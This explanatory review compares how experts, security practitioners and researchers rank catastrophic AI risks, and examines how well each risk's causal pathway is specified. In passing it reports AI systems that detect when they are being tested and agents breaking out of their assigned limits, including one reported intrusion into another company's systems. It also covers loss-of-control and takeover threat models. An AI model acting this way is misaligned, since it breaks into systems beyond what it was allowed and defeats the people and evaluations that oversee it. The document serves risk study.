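# Which catastrophic AI risks experts, developers and the public rank highest, and how far each has a specified causal pathway

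## What a risk ranking measures, and what makes a threat model specific

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale. The harm might come from people who use AI as a weapon, from AI systems that nobody can stop, or from slower damage to jobs and political institutions. The most extreme form is existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

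When survey researchers, pollsters and journalists ask which of these dangers is the most serious, different groups give quite different answers. Company leaders tend to name a pathogen that someone builds with AI's help, which is also the answer Axios reporters hear most often in informal talks across the industry, according to InternetUA's *Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ* (2026). AI researchers who answer in their own words name malicious use and misinformation, while the public often names job losses.

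Some of this is plain disagreement about what AI will do. But some of it may come from the word "serious". A person can call a risk the most serious because it is the most likely, because it would do the most damage, because it worries them most, or because it most needs action. These come apart easily. Take three invented risks, with invented numbers for the next ten years:

| Risk | Chance that it happens | Loss if it happens | Chance times loss | Loss that $1 billion of prevention would avert | People who say it worries them |
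|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of AI fraud | 90% | $20 billion | $18 billion | $6 billion | 60% |
| Attack on the power grid | 10% | $500 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion | 20% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.5% | $8,000 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion | 35% |

Ranked by likelihood, fraud comes first, the grid attack second and the pandemic last. Ranking them by size of loss reverses the order, and multiplying likelihood by loss puts the grid attack first. In this example, a billion dollars would help most against the pandemic, then against fraud, and would do little against grid attacks. People worry most about fraud, then a pandemic, then a grid attack, because most know a victim of fraud and remember a pandemic, but few have lived through a month without electricity. The table therefore produces five of the six possible orders, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

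Safety engineers keep the components of a risk separate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on an older definition in which those components are a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. One of its examples is the UK's National Risk Register, which plots impact on one axis and likelihood on the other. A reader can then compare a pandemic with a cyberattack without first deciding whether impact or likelihood matters more.

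*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a real result similar to the invented example. It used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. The study had 272 experts and a list of 24 risks. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them for the years to 2030, but twentieth by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks were near the top both times, so the two senses don't always diverge.

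The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two questions had different sets of raters. Everyone chose their concerns from the full list but rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. The severity ratings also reflect likelihood. According to the study's web page, MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts assigned probabilities across a scale from negligible to catastrophic harm, so the result is closer to "chance times loss" than to "loss if it happens".

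### Classes of risk

Ranking risks requires first deciding what counts as one risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about. Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with AI, such as fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary errors, such as made-up facts, to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society and the economy and have no single culprit or breakdown. The main example is the effect on the labour market.

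The authors warn that these classes overlap and leave things out, and that including a risk doesn't mean they think it likely or severe. Their chapter on risks has no separate section on autonomous weapons or on power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting political or economic dominance through AI. Power concentration is also hard to place in one class, since it could involve both deliberate misuse by a government and a slow, unplanned change in institutions.

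*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classified them in two ways. The classification by cause records whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. The classification by type of harm has seven domains and 24 subdomains, the same 24 that the Delphi experts judged.

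How the list groups risks affects any ranking that uses it. Biological weapons, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks share a single subdomain, so an expert who selects it may be thinking of any of the three. The list splits misinformation across two domains, one covering false statements that a system produces by accident and the other covering deliberate disinformation campaigns, so a researcher who writes "misinformation" on a survey form could mean either.

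The repository counts how often authors wrote about each risk, so it is not a ranking of the risks' importance. The average framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains. Risks from several AI systems interacting appear in just 7% of frameworks, which does not show that they matter little. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact.

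### From a class of risk to a threat model

Unlike a risk category, a threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and what could stop it. The causal pathway is the chain of steps from an AI system to the harm.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that AI writers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although in safety engineering a hazard is a condition that can produce harm, while risk also includes the likelihood and severity of that harm. Touzet and colleagues reserve "threat modelling" for cases with an adversary who intends harm. Alignment researchers use "threat model" more broadly, in a sense that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likens to a "hazardous event" in safety engineering. The broader sense is more useful for comparing risks, because some, such as mass unemployment, have no attacker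 but still need an explanation of how they would happen.

Five questions bring out how specific a threat model is:

1. Who or what starts the harm?
2. What does AI add?
3. What steps lie between the start and the harm?
4. What could stop it?
5. How does the harm reach the size that people claim for it?

Most of this follows Touzet and colleagues, who say a scenario should specify the initiating hazard, the preconditions, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers that may hold or fail, and the final harm. The question about AI should be asked separately because biological attacks, computer break-ins and dictatorships are all older than AI.

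A dam failure illustrates these questions. It starts with an exceptional storm. Climate warming corresponds to AI in an AI threat model because it makes such storms more frequent, and the engineer wants to know by how much. The reservoir fills, the spillway gates jam, water runs over the top and cuts through the earth wall, and a flood travels down the valley. Working gates or an operator who lowers the water in time could prevent the flood, and sirens could get people out of the way. The number of deaths depends on who lives below the dam, how far away they are and whether they are asleep.

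Suppose, using invented numbers, that the storm comes once in a hundred years, the gates jam in one such storm in twenty, the overflow breaks the wall half the time, and the sirens fail one time in ten. Multiplying these gives a flood that hits the town without warning once in 40,000 years. But suppose the gates and the sirens share a power line. If the gates have jammed, the line is probably down, and the sirens might then fail one time in two. The unwarned flood would then come once in 8,000 years, five times as often. The cheapest remedy is a battery for the sirens, which nobody would find by ranking "dam failure" against "earthquake".

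AI risk models have the same problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Checking it quickly becomes laborious, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form forty-five.

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from AI over what they could do with other available tools. Jackson and colleagues describe a set of cyberattack models that distinguish several forms of uplift: more attackers, more attacks per attacker, a higher chance of success at each step, and more damage per attack. Someone who says only that AI "helps hackers" hasn't specified which of these they mean. Measuring uplift also requires a baseline without AI, which is becoming harder to establish as people build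 AI into their ordinary work in ways outsiders can't see. The workshop report suggests that studies with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to estimate uplift.

"Catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. California's law on frontier AI, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, sets it at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The Delphi study's examples of catastrophe are more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The failure of a dam above a single town could meet California's threshold but fall far short of the Delphi study's examples. A causal pathway that reaches the smaller harm therefore needs further steps before it can support a claim about the larger one.

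Answers to these questions can be sorted into four grades by their support: people have observed the step in the world, researchers have shown it in experiments, experts judge it likely, or whoever wrote the threat model assumes it. For the dam, river records show how often large storms come, and laboratory tests on scale models show how water cuts through an earth wall. An engineer judges how likely these particular gates are to jam, and the claim that people will leave their beds when a siren sounds may be only an assumption.

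The first three grades match the kinds of evidence that Jackson and colleagues discuss, all of which they find to have weaknesses. Reports of real incidents are patchy and seldom make clear how much AI contributed. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, are better evidence that an ability exists than of how likely anyone is to use it, and some systems can detect when they are being tested. Experts have biases and need data from incidents and benchmarks before they can judge much. The grades are therefore rough, and a careful experiment can be stronger evidence than a badly documented incident.

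Evidence grades should apply to the individual steps of a causal pathway. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as uneven across risks, with solid data on some and mainly modelling, laboratory work and theory on others. Evidence can also be uneven across the steps of a single pathway. If every step has to happen for the harm to occur, good evidence for the early steps does little to support an assumed step near the end.

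### Pathway modelling

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives one reason to ask for this detail. It observes that prominent people warn of human extinction from AI mostly in vague terms, with few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems would cause it. The paper takes six commonly discussed risks and specifies a hazard, an event and a consequence for each, then draws a flowchart of one example scenario and marks where someone could intervene. For biological misuse, the hazard is a capable model, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The model's capability is classed as a hazard rather than a harm because the same model can serve medical research.

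Drawing the chart affects how one would respond to the risk. People can act against biological misuse early, by limiting what the model can do, or late, by containing an outbreak. Chin also models a gradual loss of control in which capable AI displaces human labour until people lose their autonomy. In that case the hazard is something most people want, so measures have to come later and address how society adapts to AI and how people without jobs make a living.

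The exercise also reveals risks for which nobody has specified much of a pathway. For war resulting from an AI race, the "event" entry is that any event could be the trigger, which is honest but leaves the middle of the model nearly empty. For a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, Chin uses a work of fiction, because people who argue for this risk usually don't spell out the physical steps. They argue that catastrophe is the default result of building such a system. One can have good reason to expect defeat by a much stronger opponent without knowing its moves, so the omission isn't necessarily a flaw. But the argument then depends more on earlier steps (that someone builds the system, that its goals conflict with human ones, and that it seeks power), and those need grades like any others.

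The scale of harm is another weak point. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophe and pairs each risk with a historical precedent. For biological weapons, the precedent is a 2001 attack in the United States that killed five people and infected 17 others. This is good evidence that a skilled person can make and release an agent, but how such an attack could kill several million people still needs explaining.

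Chin attempts no probabilities, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) classes Chin's paper as qualitative causal mapping and argues for adding numbers to such scenarios. Touzet and colleagues also want both, arguing that people need scenarios to get a full picture of the risk and estimates to weigh one risk against another. They object to treating test scores as measures of danger, because a model's capabilities are a source of risk, and the resulting harm depends on who uses them, against whom, and what defences are in the way. They also warn that people give too much weight to figures that merely look precise. Jackson and colleagues see a benefit in building the model even before adding numbers, because it exposes hidden assumptions, missing evidence and bottlenecks, the steps that are hard to pass and so limit how likely the harm is.

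Each further step that has to happen makes a story easier to picture but less probable. A ten-step account of an AI-assisted pandemic can feel more convincing than the general claim that AI might cause one, even though the general claim covers that account and every other route. Detail does make a threat model easier to check, but finding that one pathway is blocked doesn't rule out the harm, which may still happen by another.

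## How expert panels rank risks from a fixed list

A closed question offers a fixed list of answers, so everyone judges the same risks, including some they would not have thought of. It also gives whoever writes the list a good deal of influence over the result. Two surveys published in 2026 used this format with different groups. In the Delphi study, 272 AI experts judged 24 risks. In the other survey, 111 people from the US national security community ranked AI's threats to their country. Deliberate misuse ranked at or near the top in both, but how far the two groups agree depends on what each list included under that heading.

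### The Delphi study

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the Delphi study in late 2025 and published it in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They invited people from a database of conference attendees and published authors, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and let anyone volunteer through a public form. Panelists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Of the 826 people invited from the database or on a colleague's nomination, 163 completed the survey, about one in five. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general-purpose models).

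In September 2025 the experts gave their first answers and could add their reasons. They could revise their ratings in October and again in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 took part in all three rounds.

For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Level 1, "negligible", means at most minor injuries or losses under $10,000. Level 3, "substantial", covers up to 99 deaths or $100 million in losses, and level 4, "severe", covers up to a million deaths or $10 billion. Level 5, "catastrophic", starts above a million deaths or at $100 billion. The scale describes each level for ten areas of harm, including damage to infrastructure, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy.

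The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts in this field | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
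|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems themselves can deceive, design weapons, break into computers or copy themselves. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems. The intervals indicate how much each average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not whether the experts are right.

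The order within the five means little, since the first three are tied and the fifth is only 0.05 behind. Risks with the same mean severity can also differ in their chance of catastrophe. Suppose one expert splits the points evenly between levels 3 and 4, and another splits them evenly among levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both have a mean of 3.5, but the first sees no chance of catastrophe (level 5) and the second sees a 25% chance. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities show a smaller difference of this kind, with the same mean but a five-point gap on catastrophe.

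The list has no entry for loss of control. The closest is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones, and it ranks outside the top five by mean severity. The experts gave it a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe with mitigations, 8 points lower than under business as usual, which implies about 17% without mitigations. That 17% is higher than the figure for false information, even though false information has the higher mean severity. The experts must therefore have given misalignment more weight than false information at both the mild and catastrophic ends of the scale.

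Consistent with this pattern, one panelist wrote that the outcome with a single superintelligent system tends to be either fine or catastrophic, but that the next five years are more likely to bring many narrow systems that each go wrong on a smaller scale. The definition of dangerous capabilities also mentions misaligned systems, so the rank of misalignment probably understates how much the panel worried about loss of control.

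The panel rated all 24 risks as less severe with mitigations, but still gave each at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% are in the table. The other two are environmental harm (12%), which only 34 experts rated, and inequality and unemployment (11%). Experts who commented on these two pointed to data centres' energy needs and to deeply entrenched inequality, which AI-specific measures would do little about.

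The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by well over half. One panelist thought a little coordination within the industry would greatly reduce the risk. Developers could, for example, set up a mutual insurer and use it to police one another. The same panelist was less sure about rivalry between countries.

The researchers say they can't tell from their data whether the experts found some risks easier to reduce or whether the higher estimates had more room to fall. Room to fall can't be the whole explanation, because power centralization started higher than competitive dynamics but fell by only about two-fifths. The researchers also kept their description of the mitigations short to avoid steering the experts, who may therefore have imagined quite different policies.

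The panel's experts considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Across the 24 risks, they saw information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors.

### Severity and concern

All 272 experts, whatever their field, could also choose up to three risks that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel, followed by power centralization at 23.5% and large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence at 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each got 21.6%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, about half the leading risk's share.

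Overreliance came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may seem more striking, and that experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't measure.

The second explanation looks especially strong for overreliance. The study's definition includes emotional dependence on AI, weaker social ties and a loss of autonomy, and none of the ten areas of harm covers these directly. One panelist who chose overreliance described a silent erosion of critical judgment that becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. Someone who believes this can easily make overreliance a top concern, but has to rate its severity in terms of deaths, dollars or damage to rights.

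### What counted as a catastrophe

The study estimates that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. But it counts either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe. Even at only $1 million per life, a million deaths would amount to a loss of $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold.

The financial threshold is also much easier to reach. One panelist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if the future went well for society as a whole. The researchers had already raised the threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing, because some existing damage exceeds that every year.

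The higher figure was still open to interpretation. According to another comment, AI-assisted scams already exceed a catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year". That number isn't on the scale, but it equals $100 billion spread over five years. An expert who adds up small losses around the world in this way could think catastrophe almost certain, while one who pictures a single disaster could put it at a few percent. If eight experts say 5% and two say 85%, the average is 21%, which is close to the study's figure for weapons and cyberattacks, though none of the ten believes it. The researchers report that experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was.

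In another comment, a panelist couldn't tell whether to count all the harm that involves AI or only the harm it adds. The panelist gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. It overestimates the function of some groups of patients, who then receive fewer transplants and more often die waiting. How many deaths the formula causes depends on the baseline, which is what doctors would otherwise use, and some of these patients might not have insurance that covers a better test.

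The researchers concede that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm. The experts' comments on power centralization support this. One imagined bigger companies forcing AI start-ups out of the market, at great cost to the start-ups' investors. Another imagined three companies gathering a critical mass of data and selling it to a government for surveillance. A third cited the ten largest companies' 38% share of the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Only the second resembles a small group gaining lasting political dominance, but all three contributed to the same rating.

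The categories also overlap. The researchers put a harm under "weapons and cyberattacks" if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under "dangerous capabilities" if it could result from misuse, misalignment or accident. They accept that AI helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

Competitive dynamics and governance failure are causes of harm more than harms themselves. One panelist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe releases. A single engineered pandemic could therefore count under four risks if developers raced, regulators failed, a model had a dangerous capability, and someone used it as a weapon.

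For this reason, adding up the percentages does not give the combined chance of catastrophe. With 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10% if all 18 were names for the same event. The researchers did not estimate the combined chance, and they warn against inferring a high one from their results.

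The results also depend on who gave the ratings. Experts chose their own fields, and some work on cyberattacks because they find them alarming. The researchers acknowledge this and add that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do (people with a strong measured record of predicting world events). They chose specialists anyway, because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. This is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it gives less support to the percentages.

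Their broader reply is that comparing such different harms requires a common scale. They adapted theirs from existing frameworks, tested it on six experts who thought aloud as they filled it in, and suggest a separate Delphi study to improve it. They admit that the levels may not match across areas of harm. Permanent authoritarian rule, for instance, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe rather than as real-world frequencies. They found the percentages broadly consistent with estimates from forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten, though forecasts for events involving far more deaths were much lower.

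The researchers call 10% a descriptive reference level and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. But they also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks and should trigger mandatory measures. If small changes to a questionnaire can determine whether a risk reaches 10%, that threshold is a poor basis for their conclusion, even if the conclusion is right.

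### National security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, put a different list to people who work on defence, intelligence and diplomacy. It had support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and referrals, and that 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% serve or have served in the US government, and more than 93% have engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. The report warns that such a sample probably overrepresents people who already see AI as an important policy issue.

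The survey's timing also matters. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey opened right after the arrival of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. It closed just before the news that an autonomous OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems.

When respondents ranked the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 51% included automated disinformation. Security weaknesses in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI were each included by 39%. The misuse option gave "AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons" as its examples, so the 72% can't be split between biological and cyber threats. Some respondents then answered further questions in their own areas, which separate the two, but few people answered them.

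**Biological and chemical weapons.** Only 25 people answered this part, so one person's answer shifts a result by about four percentage points. A third said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone develops a biological weapon, and another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years. Just over half thought AI favours attackers, and 12% thought it favours defenders. More people were very or extremely concerned that AI would make biological research easier to misuse (64%) than were concerned to that degree about chemical research (41%).

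Mauro quotes Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who was surprised by this much agreement. She finds less of it among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Security professionals may think harder about hostile intent, or people further from the laboratory may underrate how difficult the work is, but it isn't possible to tell which from the survey.

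The written answers show much more disagreement than the percentages. Most respondents accepted that AI can already design pathogens. Some found that alarming in itself, while others thought design was easy compared with physically producing, storing and spreading an agent as part of a workable plan. Both groups could agree that AI "increases the risk" and still differ enormously over how much. Respondents also disagreed about whether small groups or state programmes are the main threat. The two disputes are connected, because if production is the hard step, better designs mainly help those who can already produce an agent, which suggests that states are the main threat. Determining which step is hardest requires laboratory evidence, which a vote can't provide.

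Of the 42 people who answered the questions on cyberattacks, 81% expected AI to improve every kind of cyber defence they were shown, but 57% thought it would shift the balance towards attackers. Their most common worries were attacks too fast for defenders to respond to (70% put this in their top three), a lower barrier for unskilled attackers (68%) and the number of attacks (57%). Just over half rated AI's ability to find and weaponise software flaws a critical risk, far more than for any other capability.

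In their comments, respondents mostly expected AI to exploit old weaknesses rather than invent new kinds of attack. They were most concerned about small operators of essential services, such as water systems and rural power companies, which have few security staff. These comments are closer to a threat model than the rankings are, because respondents explained what AI adds (speed and volume), who is exposed and why the defences fail.

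The same group was asked whether people could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its assigned limits in cyberspace. Nearly half said it depends entirely on implementation, 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and nobody was highly confident. The report's summary applies these figures to AI agents in general, which is broader than what the group was asked.

**Nuclear command.** Another 42 people answered questions about AI in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Half thought the risks of adding current or near-term AI to these systems outweigh the benefits, and 21% took a positive view. Mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations tied for the top danger with people trusting those recommendations too readily under time pressure. Each was in the top three of 62% of respondents. The outcome they feared most was an accident in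 which an AI system gives a false warning or misreads events during a crisis, and leaders escalate with only minutes to decide and no independent way to check. Some worried in particular that weaker states might automate retaliation because they fear losing their weapons in a first strike.

All 111 respondents could also choose red lines for military AI. 96% said that any decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans, and 56% would rule out weapons that kill without human authorisation. The military risk they ranked highest was AI speeding up operations beyond the point where human commanders can keep control, which 62% put in their top three. Just over half (54%) expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

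**Loss of control.** The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032, and gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Respondents disagreed widely on that chance, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%. They were also evenly divided, at 39% each, over whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI.

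Far fewer respondents expected mass death. About a quarter gave at least a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many respondents must therefore think that AI can escape human control without killing millions. The phrase "outside human control" could cover anything from a permanent takeover to an agent that briefly leaves its test environment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several cases of AI agents breaking out of their limits that became public soon after the survey closed.

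About 25 of 111 respondents clearly put the risk of an AI catastrophe above the level they think society should accept. They make up 45% of the 56 people who gave usable answers on both the risk and the acceptable limit. The report highlights a higher figure of 61%, which also counts the 16% who chose the same range for both and whose risk estimate could therefore lie on either side of their limit.

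### How the list shapes the ranking

The Delphi specialists rated weapons and cyberattacks among the three most severe risks, the whole panel ranked them first among its concerns, and they were the examples given in the threat that practitioners ranked highest. The wording, participants and dates all differed, so this agreement isn't an accident of one questionnaire. Fixed lists are good for establishing such agreement. They can also show that people considered a risk but didn't choose it, whereas people who leave a risk out of an open answer may simply have forgotten it.

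The experts may agree less than their rankings suggest, though, because each heading covers both biological and computer attacks. Measures that would reassure someone who fears a pandemic would not reassure someone who fears a blackout. More rounds of a Delphi study wouldn't necessarily fix this, because people can settle on the same number for different reasons.

The framing of a question also affects how people rank risks. "Threats to US national security" brings foreign adversaries to mind and gives respondents little reason to think about what the American government or American companies might do with AI at home. The Delphi question had no such frame, and power centralization came second among the experts' concerns. The practitioners showed some concern about this subject, since 52% wanted a red line against AI in mass surveillance, but this was the least popular red line offered. The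 order of the options, which was the same for everyone, may also have affected their ranking.

Finally, a list can split one pathway across several entries. The false alarm that the nuclear specialists feared involves no intent to harm, so it isn't misuse. In the Delphi list, the faulty warning would fit best under AI systems that lack capability or robustness, and the leaders' misplaced trust in it under overreliance. Neither entry is in the top five by severity, and overreliance is twentieth. Someone who read only that ranking would have no reason to look for a route to nuclear war in either entry.

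## What AI researchers say when asked openly, and when asked for probabilities

An open question shows what people think of unprompted, but someone then has to sort thousands of loosely worded replies, and the sorting can shape the result as much as a list of answers to choose from would. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) put such a question to AI researchers in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and reported that only 3% were most worried about existential risk. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked a similar population for probabilities in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The two teams have criticised each other's methods, but their results conflict much less than they appear to.

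### Worries in researchers' own words

O'Donovan's team, at University College London, found its participants through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It collected articles from January 2020 to February 2024 in four fields (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing) and identified 165,226 authors. In June 2024 it emailed a random sample of 99,516. The paper bases its 7.6% response rate on the 7,595 people who had started the survey by 22 July. Only 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of the number invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. They came from 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), the UK (11%) and China (8%), though the survey was only in English.

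One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand instead. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories, which the team discussed and cut to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

No single worry dominated the answers. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4%. Slightly more people worried about hype (5.1%) or public misunderstanding of AI (5.4%), and 1.4% said nothing worried them.

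The two leading categories are hard to tell apart. The team defined malicious use as intentional harm and misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, but its example of misuse is an answer about AI "in the wrong hands", which sounds intentional. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people who worried about misuse described a particular use, so it was often unclear whom they had in mind or what would follow. Someone who wrote "bad actors" might have been picturing a pandemic or a flood of fake product reviews. The most common worry therefore comes with almost no threat model, and it isn't safe to assume it is the same worry that led the Delphi panel to rank weapons and cyberattacks first.

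The same researchers also chose from a fixed list of ways AI could harm people's lives, which the UK's Office for National Statistics had used in a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups' top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Fourth was worse customer service for the public and less social contact for the researchers. The comparison is rough because one survey was national and the other global, but O'Donovan and colleagues checked the UK-based researchers separately and found no large differences.

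The question format affected the answers. When researchers answered in their own words, privacy accounted for 4.0% of answers, security for 1.2% and fraud for 0.9%. Researchers seem to readily recognise data misuse and cybercrime as harms when shown a list, but seldom regard them as their main concern.

Researchers and the public disagreed far more about benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Nine percent of researchers thought the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

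### The "only 3%" headline

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives, and as a sign that researchers see AI as "normal technology", whose harms come mainly from how people use it. The percentage isn't enough to show this, because the question asked only for each person's greatest worry. Someone who expects AI-made falsehoods at every election but also sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction later this century can sensibly answer "misinformation".

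The answers were also so scattered that every category's percentage is small. The average was 2.7%. Existential risk was slightly above that, and the leading category was only about three times as large.

The result also depends on how the team divided the categories. It counted existential risk (3.4%) separately from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). The team could put each answer in up to three categories, so between 4% and 12% of people gave an answer that fell into at least one of these five. The share is 12% if no answer went into more than one of them, and 4% if every answer went into three.

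The share of answers that mention existential risk, alignment or both is probably nearer to 12%, judging by another group of categories. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of them, so few answers can have been counted in more than one category. Existential risk and alignment may overlap more.

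Even so, 12% would overestimate how many people most fear extinction. One answer under "advanced AI" said only that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in every area) is "the most interesting one". A person worried about alignment may be thinking of a flawed system that makes medical decisions. Combining related topics also produces larger shares for other concerns. Misinformation, manipulation, low-quality content and the difficulty of telling AI from human work add up to as much as 12.5%. On the other hand, anyone who most feared an engineered pandemic would probably have been counted under malicious use.

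Karanam concedes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry. Which risk respondents considered worst depended more on what they thought AI would become. The 51% who agreed that AGI is inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%).

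The answers are also old for this field, because the survey closed before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two years before the agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the risk that automated AI research will outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of researchers agree.

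*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of researchers said a slower pace of progress would make them most optimistic. The two questions are too different to measure a change in concern, but the results give no reason to think it has fallen since 2024.

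### Probabilities of extinction

Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 took part. A peer-reviewed journal published the results in October 2025.

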